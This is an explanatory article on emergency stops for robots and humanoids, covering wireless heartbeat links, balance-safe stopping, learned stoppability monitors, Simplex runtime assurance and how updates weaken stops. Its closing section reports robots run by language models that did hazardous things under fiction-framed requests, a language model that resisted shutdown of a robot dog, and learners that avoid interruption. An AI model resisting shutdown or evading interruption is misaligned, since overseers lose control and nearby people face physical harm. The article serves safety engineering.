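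IEC 62745 also governs what happens when the link comes back. If a supervisor is holding a joystick forward when the signal drops and is still holding it when the signal returns, the machine must not start moving. It must ignore movement commands until it has received a neutral message (one with no hazardous command) and the supervisor has acted deliberately, for instance by releasing the joystick and pushing it again.

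### Why the link needs authentication

Checksums and running numbers protect against accidental errors but do little against a person who wants to deceive the robot, because anyone who knows the published formula can calculate a correct checksum. Spot's challenge has the same limit. Flipping its bits requires no secret, so the robot has to use a separate login to establish who is calling.

If heartbeats are not authenticated, an outsider could send them and keep a robot moving after the supervisor's device has gone silent. This would defeat the scheme, which relies on silence to stop the robot. An outsider who only blocks the radio causes the robot to stop, as designed, though the stop is disruptive and may be dangerous for a robot that cannot stop safely where it is.

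The 2017 edition of the standard requires protection against unauthorized use only where a machine needs it. The draft second edition (IEC, 2025) requires it for every safety-related wireless control and adds a section on cybersecurity, with levels of protection against jamming and the replay of recorded messages. National committees finished voting on the draft in February 2026, and its text may still change.

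### Which updates can change the link

A software update can alter almost every number in these calculations, most obviously the timeout. Raising it from 200 ms to one second, perhaps to get rid of false stops, would lengthen the 0.94 m in the example to 2.1 m. Release notes can be confusing about timeouts. According to Boston Dynamics, version 4.0.0 of Spot's software gave client programs a default "keep-alive" of five seconds. That setting is meant to help them reconnect faster after a network failure and is separate from the timeout that stops the robot.

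Network drivers affect how many heartbeats arrive. A Wi-Fi device constantly adjusts its transmission speed, and higher speeds generally need a stronger signal. Chiavassa, Scanzio and Cena (2025), in *Wi-Fi Rate Adaptation for Moving Equipment in Industrial Environments*, point out that the choice of speed greatly affects whether a packet reaches its destination. A new driver may set the speed differently, let the radio sleep between messages to save the battery, or wait longer before switching to a nearer access point. Any of these changes could lengthen the gaps between heartbeats, even if the robot's stop software is unchanged.

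Heavy processor load can delay the heartbeat software when it shares a computer with other programs. On the G1 in the Siemens cell, the program that receives the stop message runs on the same computer as the walking software. A larger learned model could keep that computer busy and delay both the check for missing heartbeats and the reaction to them. A delay of a few milliseconds may cause false stops if the timeout has no margin. A longer delay adds to the stopping distance, by 1.5 cm for every 10 ms when the robot is moving at 1.5 m/s.

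Clock drift can cause a similar problem. Boston Dynamics lists a known fault in Spot's version 4.1.0 in which a client program's clock can drift so far from the robot's that the robot rejects the program's messages. If that program is also the stop endpoint, the robot could reject its heartbeats even when they arrive on time.

Operator apps are the easiest part to overlook, because they may come from another company and update on their own schedule. When a program sends Spot a new stop configuration, the robot removes all previously registered endpoints. A function in the 2023 library does this and leaves the calling program as the only endpoint. A plugin from DroneDeploy, a company that makes software for drones and robots, has settings for the stop role and for editing the configuration, and its example file turns editing on.

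An app that replaces the configuration at start-up can therefore disconnect a working stop button. The old button's program gets an error at its next check-in and disables itself. Boston Dynamics leaves displaying that error to each app's developer, so in a carelessly written app the button might look unchanged.

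## Stopping a robot that must keep its balance

A robot that halts whenever its heartbeat fails is safer only if the halt does no harm. Agility Robotics placed the safety controller for an early version of its humanoid Digit outside the robot, and Digit fell over when the connection had problems. Agility later added an onboard safety controller and a category 1 stop, which also covers lost communication.

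### Why a walking robot falls when its power goes

An industrial arm sits on a fixed base, and its brakes hold it in place without electricity. A standing humanoid carries most of its weight high above two small feet, and its motors make constant corrections to keep that weight over them. Without these corrections, any lean grows, soon doubling about every 0.2 seconds if the robot's centre of mass is 0.8 m above the ground. A walking robot is even less stable, because in each step its body is already tipping towards where the next foot will land.

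If stopping a walking robot makes it fall, the fall can be more dangerous than the walking. The newest Digit weighs 284 pounds (129 kg) and is nearly six feet tall (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Launches Digit 5*). Walking at 1 m/s, it has about 64 joules of kinetic energy, which a stop is supposed to remove. If the robot collapses and its centre of mass drops by, say, 0.75 m, the fall releases about 950 joules, roughly 15 times as much.

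A robot that must keep its balance can fall when its power is cut, but machinery standards assume that a machine without power is harmless. Ding and colleagues call this mismatch the "fail-passive gap". In the humanoid cell at Siemens, a radio message and the robot's walking software replace the switches that would cut power on an ordinary machine, where those switches are the part of the stopping chain that is easy to certify.

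In *It's a major inflection point for humanity*, Flaig asked Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst why a Digit robot had collapsed at a demonstration in Chicago. Hurst explained that when Digit trips with everything working, it puts out its arms, catches itself and gets up again. In Chicago, a software bug made the safety system report a fault that did not exist. The system then shut down the power electronics, as a conventional safety system should after a fault, so the robot fell without being able to catch itself. Both the hardware and software were prototypes, and Agility fixed the bug a week later.

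Nathan Bivans of FORT Robotics, the company behind Digit 5's stop pendant, warns in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that cutting a walking humanoid's power may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. He has a commercial interest in alternatives, but his claim is physically sound. However, if the walking software has failed and the robot is thrashing about, a controlled stop that depends on that software may not work, and a fall may do less harm. A humanoid therefore probably also needs a way to cut its power as a last resort.

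### Where the next foot must land

How fast a humanoid can stop depends on where it is in its stride. It can slow down quickly when both feet are on the ground. With one foot in the air, it generally cannot stop immediately, according to Ding and colleagues. It first has to place that foot at or near the capture point, the spot where a foot must land for the body to come to rest above it.

A simple model shows how far ahead that spot is. Treat the robot as a single weight that moves at a constant height h on a weightless leg, with a foot the size of a point. When the weight is a horizontal distance x from the foot, gravity pushes it away from the foot with an acceleration of (g/h)·x, where g is 9.81 m/s². A body approaching the foot therefore slows down, and after passing over it speeds up again. The body comes to rest exactly above the foot if its speed v at the moment the foot lands satisfies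 v² = (g/h)·x², so

x = v/√(g/h)

If the foot lands closer than the distance needed to stop the robot, the body rolls over it and keeps going. If the foot lands farther away, the body stops short of it and tips backwards.

For h = 0.8 m, the capture point is 0.29 m ahead of the body at 1.0 m/s and 0.43 m ahead at 1.5 m/s. A robot that can step only 0.35 m ahead can halt in one step at speeds up to about 1.2 m/s. An update that raises its walking speed from 1.0 to 1.5 m/s would take it past that limit, even if the stop software stays the same.

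The faster robot can avoid falling if it has room for a second step. A first step of 0.35 m slows its body to about 0.87 m/s as the body passes over the foot. The new capture point is then 0.25 m ahead, within reach. The body comes to rest after 0.60 m, about twice the distance the slower robot needs.

The model assumes that the foot arrives instantly, which makes stopping look easier than it is. If the robot passes over its standing foot at 1.0 m/s and needs 0.3 seconds to swing the other leg forward, its body is moving at 1.6 m/s by the time that foot lands, and the capture point is out of reach, 0.46 m ahead of the body. The model also treats the foot as a point, which makes stopping look harder than it is, because a real foot can push with its heel and toes. It leaves out swinging arms, slippery floors and changes in body height.

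Ding and colleagues point out that stopping too abruptly can make the robot fall, by pushing it beyond what its balance software can recover from. They also advise planning safety distances for the slowest case, when the stop command arrives in mid-step. If a person and the robot are walking towards each other at 1.6 m/s and 1.0 m/s respectively, the gap between them can shrink by almost 2.9 m in the 1.1 seconds that the Siemens cell takes in its worst case.

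### Standing, kneeling, sitting or sinking to the floor

A humanoid's fallback controller can aim for one of four safe states.

| Safe state | Motor power | Sensing | Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | For as long as the robot stands | Tilt, joint positions and foot contact, continuously | Room for one or more steps |
| Kneeling | On the way down, and afterwards if the pose is not stable by itself | The same until the robot is down, plus the position of the floor | Room for the knees and lower legs |
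| Sitting | On the way down, little or none afterwards | The same, plus whatever is behind the robot | Room behind the hips |
| Damped collapse | Little or none | Little or none | Anywhere the robot might topple |

Standing still is the quickest way to stop and makes it easy to resume work. The Unitree G1 in the Siemens cell stops this way. But the robot must keep balancing, so a software fault, a failed sensor or a shove can still topple it minutes later, as Ding and colleagues note, whereas a machine that doesn't need to balance stays put with its power off. Standing also drains the battery. Digit 5's lasts 90 minutes, so the robot cannot stand all night waiting for someone to reach it.

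A kneeling or sitting robot has a lower centre of mass and can rest more of its body on the ground, so its motors may be able to switch off. The hard part is getting into that position, because a walking robot has to halt and then lower itself without hitting anything nearby. A load makes this more difficult. If Digit 5 holds its maximum of 50 pounds about 0.4 m in front of its own centre of mass, the combined centre of mass moves forward by 6 cm. The fallback controller needs to allow for that shift, or the robot may tip forward as it lowers itself.

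The robot can also cut power to only part of its body. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility describes a robot that powers off parts of itself when it recognises a person. For example, it might switch off its arms while its legs keep it balanced.

In a damped collapse, the joints resist movement, so the body sinks instead of dropping. This is roughly what the four-legged RBQ does when someone presses the button on its body. A humanoid has farther to fall, and researchers have tried to soften the landing by keeping the motors working. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compared several ways for a G1 to fall. Letting every joint go limp produced the highest accelerations and joint forces, with impact peaks above 400 N.

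*SafeFall* (2025) describes a small neural network that detects when the robot can no longer avoid a fall. A second learned controller then takes over to spread out the impact and protect fragile parts. The system reduced damage to a real G1 in forward, backward and sideways falls, including one in which a rope tripped the robot while it was running at 3 m/s.

These methods are designed mainly to protect the robot. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a falling person can sacrifice an arm to protect the head, but a robot with any broken part has to stop work and wait for repair. A fall that spares the robot's wrists can still injure someone standing beside it. The softer landings also need working motors and software, so they can't help once a stop has cut the power.

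### Digit 5's way of getting down

Agility announced Digit 5 in a press release on 15 September, according to *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026). In the company's promotional video, as Tangermann describes it, the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, said the response depends on what kind of human presence the robot detects.

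Agility Robotics says an onboard Nvidia computer runs the software that detects people. Koetsier reports that an independent safety controller backs it up, and that the robot gives visual and audible signals. These signals warn people when the robot is about to move, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg report.

Lowering the robot early is a sensible way to avoid the balance problem. If it detects a person from far enough away, it has time to finish its step and get down before they come within reach. This is less useful when someone steps out from behind a shelf a metre away. A supervisor's emergency stop can also come at any point in the stride, giving the robot no time to prepare. Koetsier reports that the pendant halts the robot "in an instant", but that description leaves unclear whether Digit 5 then stands,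 kneels or sits, or whether its motors stay on.

There is little independent evidence so far. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites, but earlier Digits worked behind barriers, so those hours provide little evidence about kneeling near people. Early access to Digit 5 begins in mid-2027. According to the Bloomberg report, humanoids with legs remain less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels. ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for robots that balance actively, is still in development.

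### From which states a stop succeeds

The capture point covers one danger, falling forwards. A real humanoid can also fall sideways, hit a table with its arm or bend a joint too far. Working out by calculation which of its possible states allow a safe stop is impractical, so Sun and colleagues trained a neural network, called a monitor, to estimate it. Their March 2026 study starts from a stoppability value:

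V(x) = the probability that the fallback controller, if triggered in state x, reaches its end pose within a time limit without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint-limit violation on the way

A state includes the positions and speeds of the robot's joints and body. The safe-stoppable set contains every state for which V(x) is at least a chosen threshold, α. With α = 0.95, for example, the robot is inside the set when a stop would succeed at least 95 times in 100.

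The team used a G1 robot with 29 powered joints. It picked up an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to a marked area and put it down. The fallback controller brought the robot to an upright pose with both feet on the ground and its arms in a set position. The controller had no information about the conveyor or anything else around the robot.

To avoid wrecking a robot, Sun and colleagues recorded the states it passed through and simulated a stop from each one. For the real-robot runs, a headset overlaid a virtual workplace on the room, so the G1 could "collide" with a conveyor that was not there. Most states in such recordings are easy cases, so the team concentrated on the difficult ones:

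1. Record three runs of the task, take states at even intervals and simulate a stop from each.
2. Train the monitor to predict which stops succeed.
3. Test it on a separate set of states and find where its errors are largest.
4. Record three more runs, take many states from the difficult parts and few from the rest, simulate those stops, and train the monitor again on all the data.

In simulation, the team repeated the last two steps 17 times, for a total of 54 runs. The table compares this targeted sampling with sampling at even intervals. A "safe" state is one from which the simulated stop succeeded.

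| Test | Sampling | Runs used | States used | Correct on safe states | Correct on unsafe states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Targeted | 54 | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Simulation | Even | 54 | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |
| Simulation | Even | 30 | 7,212 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
| Real robot | Targeted | 33 | 4,099 | 70.0% | 94.1% |
| Real robot | Even | 33 | 6,820 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

Targeted sampling needed about 40% fewer simulated stops, with a small loss of accuracy. In simulation, the monitor still passed about 12 of every 100 unsafe states as safe. In the real-robot test, it missed about 6 of every 100 unsafe states but also raised a false alarm on 30 of every 100 safe ones. Sun and colleagues consider that a good trade-off because a missed danger is worse than an unnecessary stop. That many false alarms would be hard to tolerate in a factory if every alarm halted the robot.

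The real-robot figures come from only five test runs. The states came from a real G1, but the outcomes came from simulated stops, so the test measures how well the monitor predicts the simulator. It does not show whether the simulator correctly predicts real falls. Connecting the monitor to the robot so that it triggers stops automatically remains future work.

### What made the stops fail

Steady walking was largely safe, and the danger rose while the robot was picking up or putting down the object. In most failures, the legs stood still while the upper body hit something. The fallback controller moved the arms to their set position regardless of what was in the way. Most of the unsafe states were not ones that the capture point would predict.

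About 29% of the evenly sampled states in the 54 simulated runs were unsafe, meaning that the simulator predicted a collision or a fall if a supervisor pressed stop at that moment. This is consistent with Ding and colleagues' finding that their G1 stayed upright in all 12 lost-link trials, because they checked whether the robot toppled, whereas Sun and colleagues also counted an arm hitting the conveyor.

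A fairly easy improvement may therefore be to have the fallback controller first move the arms clear of nearby objects. Sun and colleagues propose using the failures to improve the fallback controller, or adding another controller that brings the robot back into the safe-stoppable set before it stops. The results are weaker evidence about stopping mid-stride at speed, since few of the failures seem to have involved that.

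Floor friction also affected accuracy. The team trained one monitor with simulated friction between 0.7 and 1.3, then tested it with friction as high as 2.0. Its accuracy on unsafe states fell from 88.8% to 74.7%, while its accuracy on safe states barely changed. A very grippy floor stops the feet from sliding slightly during a hard halt, so the body tips over the edge of the foot instead. The share of unsafe states also rose, from 30.5% to 36.8%. Together, these changes meant the monitor missed a dangerous state in about 9% of all cases instead of 3%.

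A supervisor would notice no change in the monitor's behaviour in states it had been classifying correctly. The monitor would still report that a stop is safe, but those reports would be wrong more often.

### Does 99% accuracy meet a safety rating?

Sun and colleagues write that accuracy above 99% on unsafe states "fundamentally satisfies" the requirements of safety integrity level 2, or SIL 2. They reach 99.38% in simulation by changing the monitor's threshold. At that setting it recognises only 62.05% of safe states, so it would raise a false alarm on 38 of every 100. (Lower thresholds make the monitor stricter in this experiment, although the paper's definition implies the opposite. The score it used probably measures danger instead of safety.)

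The percentage of correctly classified states does not support the claim, because safety ratings for functions in regular use limit the number of dangerous failures per hour. For performance level d, roughly equivalent to SIL 2, the limit is one dangerous failure per million hours, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

Comparing the two requires knowing how often the robot enters an unsafe state. Suppose it does so once an hour and the monitor misses 0.62% of those states. That makes 0.0062 misses an hour, or 6,200 times the upper limit for level d. A miss causes harm only if someone also triggers a stop at the wrong moment. But even if only one miss in 1,000 caused harm, the rate would still be about six times the limit. A robot that picks something up every minute would enter unsafe states far more often than once an hour.

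The 99% may come from a different scale, which the general standard IEC 61508 uses for safety functions needed no more than once a year. On that scale, SIL 2 means failing on fewer than 1 in 100 occasions, but the scale does not apply to a monitor that checks the robot's state continuously. On either scale, a rating also requires evidence about hardware faults and about how the developers wrote and checked the software, which a test on simulated states does not provide.

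Three of the seven authors, Caiwu Ding, Tao Cui and Lingyun Wang, no longer seem to make the claim, or at least state it much more cautiously. They also wrote the August 2026 study of the Siemens cell, where they say that such a monitor can reduce the remaining risk but does not by itself provide a certifiable argument about failure rates. This view is better supported. The monitor could still help find where a stop is likely to fail, as long as nobody treats its approval as a guarantee.

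### How an update changes the odds

Sun and colleagues did not test a software update, so we have to infer its effects from their definitions and results. The two main kinds of update affect the stop differently.

A new fallback controller changes the safe-stoppable set. If the robot that can step only 0.35 m ahead has a fallback controller that can take just one step, walking at 1.5 m/s puts it outside the set. A new controller that can take two steps brings that state into the set, provided the floor ahead is clear. A controller that kneels instead of standing might make other states unsafe, such as those close to a conveyor where there's no room for the knees. The old simulated stops would then label some safe states as unsafe and some unsafe states as safe. Someone has to simulate the stops again with the new controller and retrain the monitor, even if the robot does its job as before.

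A new task policy doesn't change the set of states from which the fallback controller can stop the robot safely, but it does change how often the robot is outside that set. Suppose the robot never walked faster than 1.0 m/s under the old policy, but walks at 1.5 m/s for a fifth of the shift under the new one. With the one-step fallback controller, a stop at a random moment could then fail about one time in five, where before it never failed. The real figure could be higher, because people are more likely to press stop when a robot is moving fast or behaving oddly.

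The new task policy also takes the monitor outside its training data, which contains no stops from 1.5 m/s, so its predictions about such stops have little basis. The closest available evidence is the friction test, in which the monitor became worse at recognising danger but remained good at recognising safety. A new policy could have a larger or smaller effect.

When Sun and colleagues changed the strength of the simulated motors' corrections or the damping in the joints, accuracy on unsafe states stayed at about 88%. Motor firmware may therefore matter less than one would expect, but most failures in their task were arms hitting things, which small changes in the motors would hardly affect. The result is weak evidence about firmware that changes how a robot catches itself in mid-step.

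Some updates change the task policy and the fallback controller together. In a robot such as Figure's, where one learned controller keeps the body balanced for every task, a stop that relies on that controller would change whenever Figure retrains it. The states from which the robot can stop safely would then change at the same time as the states it usually enters, and a failed stop after the update would be hard to trace to either change. A change to the workplace can have a similar effect without an update. If someone moves a conveyor 20 cm closer, an arm movement that used to be harmless during a stop may now cause a collision.

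## Keeping the stop separate from the software that changes

If one learned controller handles both a robot's job and its stop, retraining it for a new chore also changes the stop. Engineers usually avoid this by dividing the software. They freeze a small, thoroughly checked part that contains the fallback controller and the code that decides when to use it, and the maker can change the rest as often as it likes. The frozen part receives the supervisor's stop command. It also takes over by itself if the other software is about to bring the robot into a state where a stop would no longer work.

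### Simplex: changing a controller while it runs

This design comes from factories of the 1990s, where managers were afraid to change working control software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a line manager who refused an improvement that had already worked in a pilot plant, because the technician who wrote the code had left and the last attempt to modify it had halted production.

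The standard protection at the time was to run the same program on several computers and follow the majority. That doesn't help with upgrades. If only a minority of the computers get the new version, the others outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If the majority get it and it contains a bug, the machine acts on the faulty output.

Sha and his colleagues instead paired two different controllers in what they called the Simplex architecture. One is complex, capable and possibly faulty, and the other is simple and trusted. In the form that engineers use today, the software repeats these steps many times a second:

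1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. A monitor predicts the state the machine would be in after that action.
3. If the trusted controller could still recover from that state, the action goes ahead.
4. If it could not, the trusted controller takes over at once, while recovery is still possible.
5. The complex controller gets control back when the machine is well inside the safe region, or when a person allows it.

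The monitor looks only at where the action would lead, so the complex controller can be hand-written code or a neural network.

The 1995 design also protected the trusted controller from the complex one. The complex controller could communicate with the rest of the plant only through the trusted controller. Engineers could give the trusted controller a higher priority on the processor, so that a new program stuck in a loop could not take its computing time. A new version first ran alongside the old one on live data, and the system ignored the new version's output until it had settled.

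To demonstrate this, the team had a personal computer balance an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over without constant control. Audience members could rewrite the software while it ran and insert any bug they liked. Sha and colleagues report that the changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse. This is an encouraging precedent for legged robots because, like the pendulum, they aren't made safe by cutting the power. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the method to equipment that deposits thin films in chip manufacturing.

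### Finding the states from which a machine can recover

The third step is the hard one, because a machine can be within all its limits when it is already too late to keep it from exceeding one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

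A Lyapunov function is one way to identify the recoverable states. It gives every state a number, like height in a bowl, which is zero at the resting point and must fall while the trusted controller is running. A machine that starts below a given value then stays below it. If every state below that value is within the limits, the trusted controller can recover from all of them.

Hobbs and colleagues work this out for a weight on a damped spring, whose position x and speed v must both stay between −1 and 1. The trusted controller gives it an acceleration of −x − v. Their function is

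V = 1.2x² + 0.2xv + 1.1v²

Since x changes at the rate v, and v at the rate −x − v, the terms in xv cancel and V changes at the rate

dV/dt = −0.2x² − 2v²

This is negative everywhere except at rest, so V always falls. All states with V below 1 are within the limits, so the monitor can hand over control shortly before V reaches 1.

The boundary is cautious. At x = 0.7 and v = 0.7, V is 1.225, so the monitor would already have stepped in, although the trusted controller would have kept the weight below 0.9. The drawback is that people may switch off a system that steps in when it doesn't need to. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system on F-16 fighters that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn. Yet during its development, one pilot thought a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

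### From aircraft to learned robot policies

Engineers now call this family of designs runtime assurance. It especially appeals to anyone who ships updates because, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, nobody has to repeat the safety proof when the main controller changes. They add that the main controller must still be somewhat trustworthy itself.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) sets out the design for drones. The design surrounds the untrusted "complex function" with trusted parts: an input checker, a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. The monitor acts at a threshold that engineers derive from the limits the aircraft must never cross. The 2021 edition lets makers upgrade the complex function after certification with minimal change to the approval. A robot maker can borrow the design, but following an aviation standard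 does not get a warehouse robot approved.

The approach has carried over to machines with learned components. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, uses Simplex as its last layer of protection, because testing and verification before release cannot cover everything such a machine will do.

The most informative recent test used a wheeled delivery robot that had a top speed of 1.5 m/s and had to stay within 1 m of its planned path. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) used simple path-following controllers as the trusted part and calculated in advance the positions and headings from which each could recover. They then made the main controller misbehave. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, the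 monitor checked one step (0.05 seconds) ahead, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m from its path.

On the real robot, one step was far too short. The table adds up the results for three sets of trusted controllers on circular tracks of three sizes.

| Look-ahead | Largest deviation, by set-up | Takeovers | Times over the 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 5.4–11.4 m | 48 | 27 |
| 0.25 s | 1.3–2.3 m | 58 | 36 |
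| 0.5 s | 0.6–1.1 m | 129 | 3 |
| 0.75 s | 0.4–0.7 m | 70 | 0 |

The proof was sound, but it assumed a robot whose wheels never slip and whose motors respond instantly. Looking further ahead made up for the difference between that robot and the real one. The team found the right distance by trial, so the real robot's safety depends on those trials as well as on the proof.

Jäger and colleagues then gave control of the robot to a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. In three runs on an urban track, with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path, and the trusted controllers took over three times, for about a second each. The result is good, but it comes from only three runs, and the look-ahead was between a setting that sometimes failed and one that did not.

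A different problem arises when the two controllers keep handing the robot back and forth. Heydari Shahna, Kim and Mattila (2026) studied it in *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL*, using a 6,000 kg robot with a frozen learned policy. Their supervisor software evaluates each action by its result, so the robot's situation may already have worsened when recovery starts. The recovery controller must therefore make more progress than the learned policy can undo. Suppose one bad action can add at most 2 points to a score that should fall to zero, and recovery has to remove 3 points before it hands back control. Each round then lowers the score by at least 1 point, so the switching has to end. In 24 trials on asphalt and soft ground, all eight recoveries that the software triggered succeeded. The team does not present these trials as proof that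 the robot meets the mathematical conditions.

Recovery also has to be quick enough. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticise existing methods for designing backup controllers for setting no deadline for the correction. This is a serious gap near people, since a robot may hit someone before it reaches a safe state.

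### When new firmware weakens the brakes

Whether an update preserves the guarantee depends on which part it changes. For example, suppose a wheeled robot approaches a standing person at 1.5 m/s. Its monitor and brakes take 0.1 seconds to respond, and it then brakes at 2 m/s². The robot travels 0.15 m before braking and 0.56 m while braking, so the monitor must act when the person is still at least 0.71 m away.

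Now the maker installs a new planner that takes tighter corners and passes closer to people. The monitor may have to intervene more often, but the frozen controller still stops the robot in 0.71 m. The guarantee also holds for a planner that drives at 2 m/s, as long as the monitor calculates the stopping distance from the measured speed, which gives 1.2 m. A monitor that always used 0.71 m would act too late.

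New drive firmware is another matter. Suppose it softens the braking to 1.2 m/s², perhaps to spare the gears. The robot now needs 1.09 m, but the monitor still waits until 0.71 m. The robot reaches the person at

√(1.5² − 2 × 1.2 × 0.5625) ≈ 0.95 m/s

which is almost two-thirds of its original speed. Nobody has changed a line of the monitor or the fallback controller, and a comparison of their files before and after the update would show no difference.

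In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) address the related problem of physical damage, such as a bad wheel that adds friction. They warn that the original safe region may no longer hold once the machine behaves differently. They add to Simplex a second monitor that estimates how far the machine departs from its model and switches to a more robust backup controller when the difference grows too large. Their method assumes that the sensors and actuators have not failed and that engineers know how large the change can be. Brakes that have lost 40% of their force may well fall outside those assumptions.

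A maker should therefore treat the drive firmware as part of the frozen software, even if it runs on another chip and another team maintains it. The maker could instead program the monitor with the weakest braking that any future firmware may deliver. With a setting of 1.2 m/s² from the start, the robot would be safe under both versions but would begin its stops 38 cm earlier.

### What the two parts still share

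Two strictly separate programs can still depend on the same sensor. If a laser scanner misses a person in dark clothing, the planner keeps the robot moving and the monitor does not stop it. The trusted input check in the ASTM design is meant to catch some of these errors, for example by comparing independent measurements, but it cannot help if there is only one measurement.

The F-16 system does not act when a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. This rule works because a pilot is normally flying. A robot with nobody at the controls needs to stop instead, using a method that works without the failed sensor.

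A fallback controller also shares the robot's motors and battery with the main software, so it cannot bring the robot to a controlled halt if the battery cuts out or a motor drive fails. The two often share a computer as well, as on the Unitree G1 in the Siemens cell.

An assumption about what is safe is the hardest thing to separate from the software that changes. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m).

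In a recall report filed that November, Cruise told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and that the car was designed to move out of traffic after one. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reached the same conclusion in its January 2024 report, with technical work by the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars so that they would stay where they were after a crash like this one.

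Pulling over is a reasonable safe state for a car with a burst tyre, and this car did so much as its designers intended. A completely separate pull-over controller would have done the same if it had received the same wrong report of a side impact. A humanoid that kneels after every fault could likewise kneel on someone lying at its feet.

### Why a humanoid's fallback is hard to freeze

A wheeled robot's fallback controller can be little more than a command to brake, and one number describes most of what it does. A humanoid's fallback controller has to estimate how far the body is leaning, choose where to put the next foot and move dozens of joints together. This makes it one of the most complicated programs on the robot, although Simplex calls for it to be simple.

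The recoverable region is also much harder to calculate for a humanoid. Jäger and colleagues described their wheeled robot's state with two numbers, its sideways distance from the path and its error in heading, and calculating the region for one trusted controller still took a laptop about 100 minutes. The G1 has 29 powered joints, each with a position and a speed, so describing its state takes about 70 numbers once the position, orientation and motion of the body are included. If engineers divided each number's range into only ten steps, they would have 100 combinations to check for the wheeled robot and 10⁷⁰ for the humanoid. Sun and colleagues therefore estimated the safe-stoppable set from simulated stops, which gives useful predictions but no proof.

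A maker can still freeze a learned fallback controller by keeping the same network weights from one release to the next. That prevents accidental changes to the controller, but the evidence that it works still comes from tests. The frozen controller may also become less reliable as new task policies and motor firmware change the conditions under which it has to take over.

The fallback controller also has to be running before anyone needs it. A standing humanoid's lean, if uncorrected, doubles about every 0.2 seconds, so a controller that takes 0.2 seconds to start and estimate the robot's posture has twice as much lean to correct.

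The most practical compromise is probably to freeze a few simple limits together with the fallback controller. The robot in the earlier capture-point example could halt in one step at up to about 1.2 m/s. A safety controller that triggers the stop at 1.0 m/s would keep a new task policy within that range, without needing any other information about how the policy walks. This speed limit would not prevent the arm collisions that caused most of the failures in Sun and colleagues' study.

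### Keeping the task policy away from the stop

Keeping the stop unchanged across updates achieves little if the software that does change can modify it. On Boston Dynamics' Spot, for example, a task policy with permission to send a new stop configuration could disconnect the supervisor's stop button through an ordinary bug, just as an operator app can.

The task policy should therefore have no password for the safety controller and no way to edit the controller's files, change its timeout or send heartbeats on the supervisor's behalf. The policy's movement commands should pass through the safety controller, which can block them, as the trusted unit could in the 1995 design. The policy can be notified that a stop has happened, but it should not be able to affect whether a stop happens.

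Keeping the stop separate matters more now that language models make decisions for some robots, because people can persuade these models to do things they would otherwise refuse. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) reports that a range of robots refused openly malicious commands but did hazardous things when he and his colleagues presented the request as fiction. He calls for safety layers "that don't depend on the AI being right", including a physical emergency brake. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlling a robot dog resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials.

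A policy that cannot access the stop can still learn to avoid situations in which people use it. Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute analysed this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They imagine a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or do the more valuable job of fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to switch it off and carry it in. The robot may learn to stay indoors, even though nobody intended this.

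Whether it does depends on the learning method. Suppose that fetching a box earns 1 point, sorting earns 0.6 and an interrupted trip earns nothing. Two classic methods judge the decision to go outside by what follows it:

- **Sarsa** uses the value of the action that the robot actually takes next. Half the time that action is a forced stop, so going outside is worth 0.5 and the robot learns to stay in.
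- **Q-learning** uses the value of the best action available next, whether or not the robot gets to take it. Going outside is still worth 1, so the robot keeps going out.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that interruptions do not distort what Q-learning eventually learns. They do distort what Sarsa learns, but a small change fixes this by making its calculation use the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

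The proof covers only a finite number of situations, and the robot has to try all of them repeatedly. Some interruptions therefore have to be skipped during training so the robot can learn what would have happened without them. A robot run by a large neural network in a busy warehouse doesn't meet these conditions. Many walking controllers are also trained with methods that, like Sarsa, learn from the actions the robot took, which is harmless as long as the training happens in a simulator where nobody presses stop.

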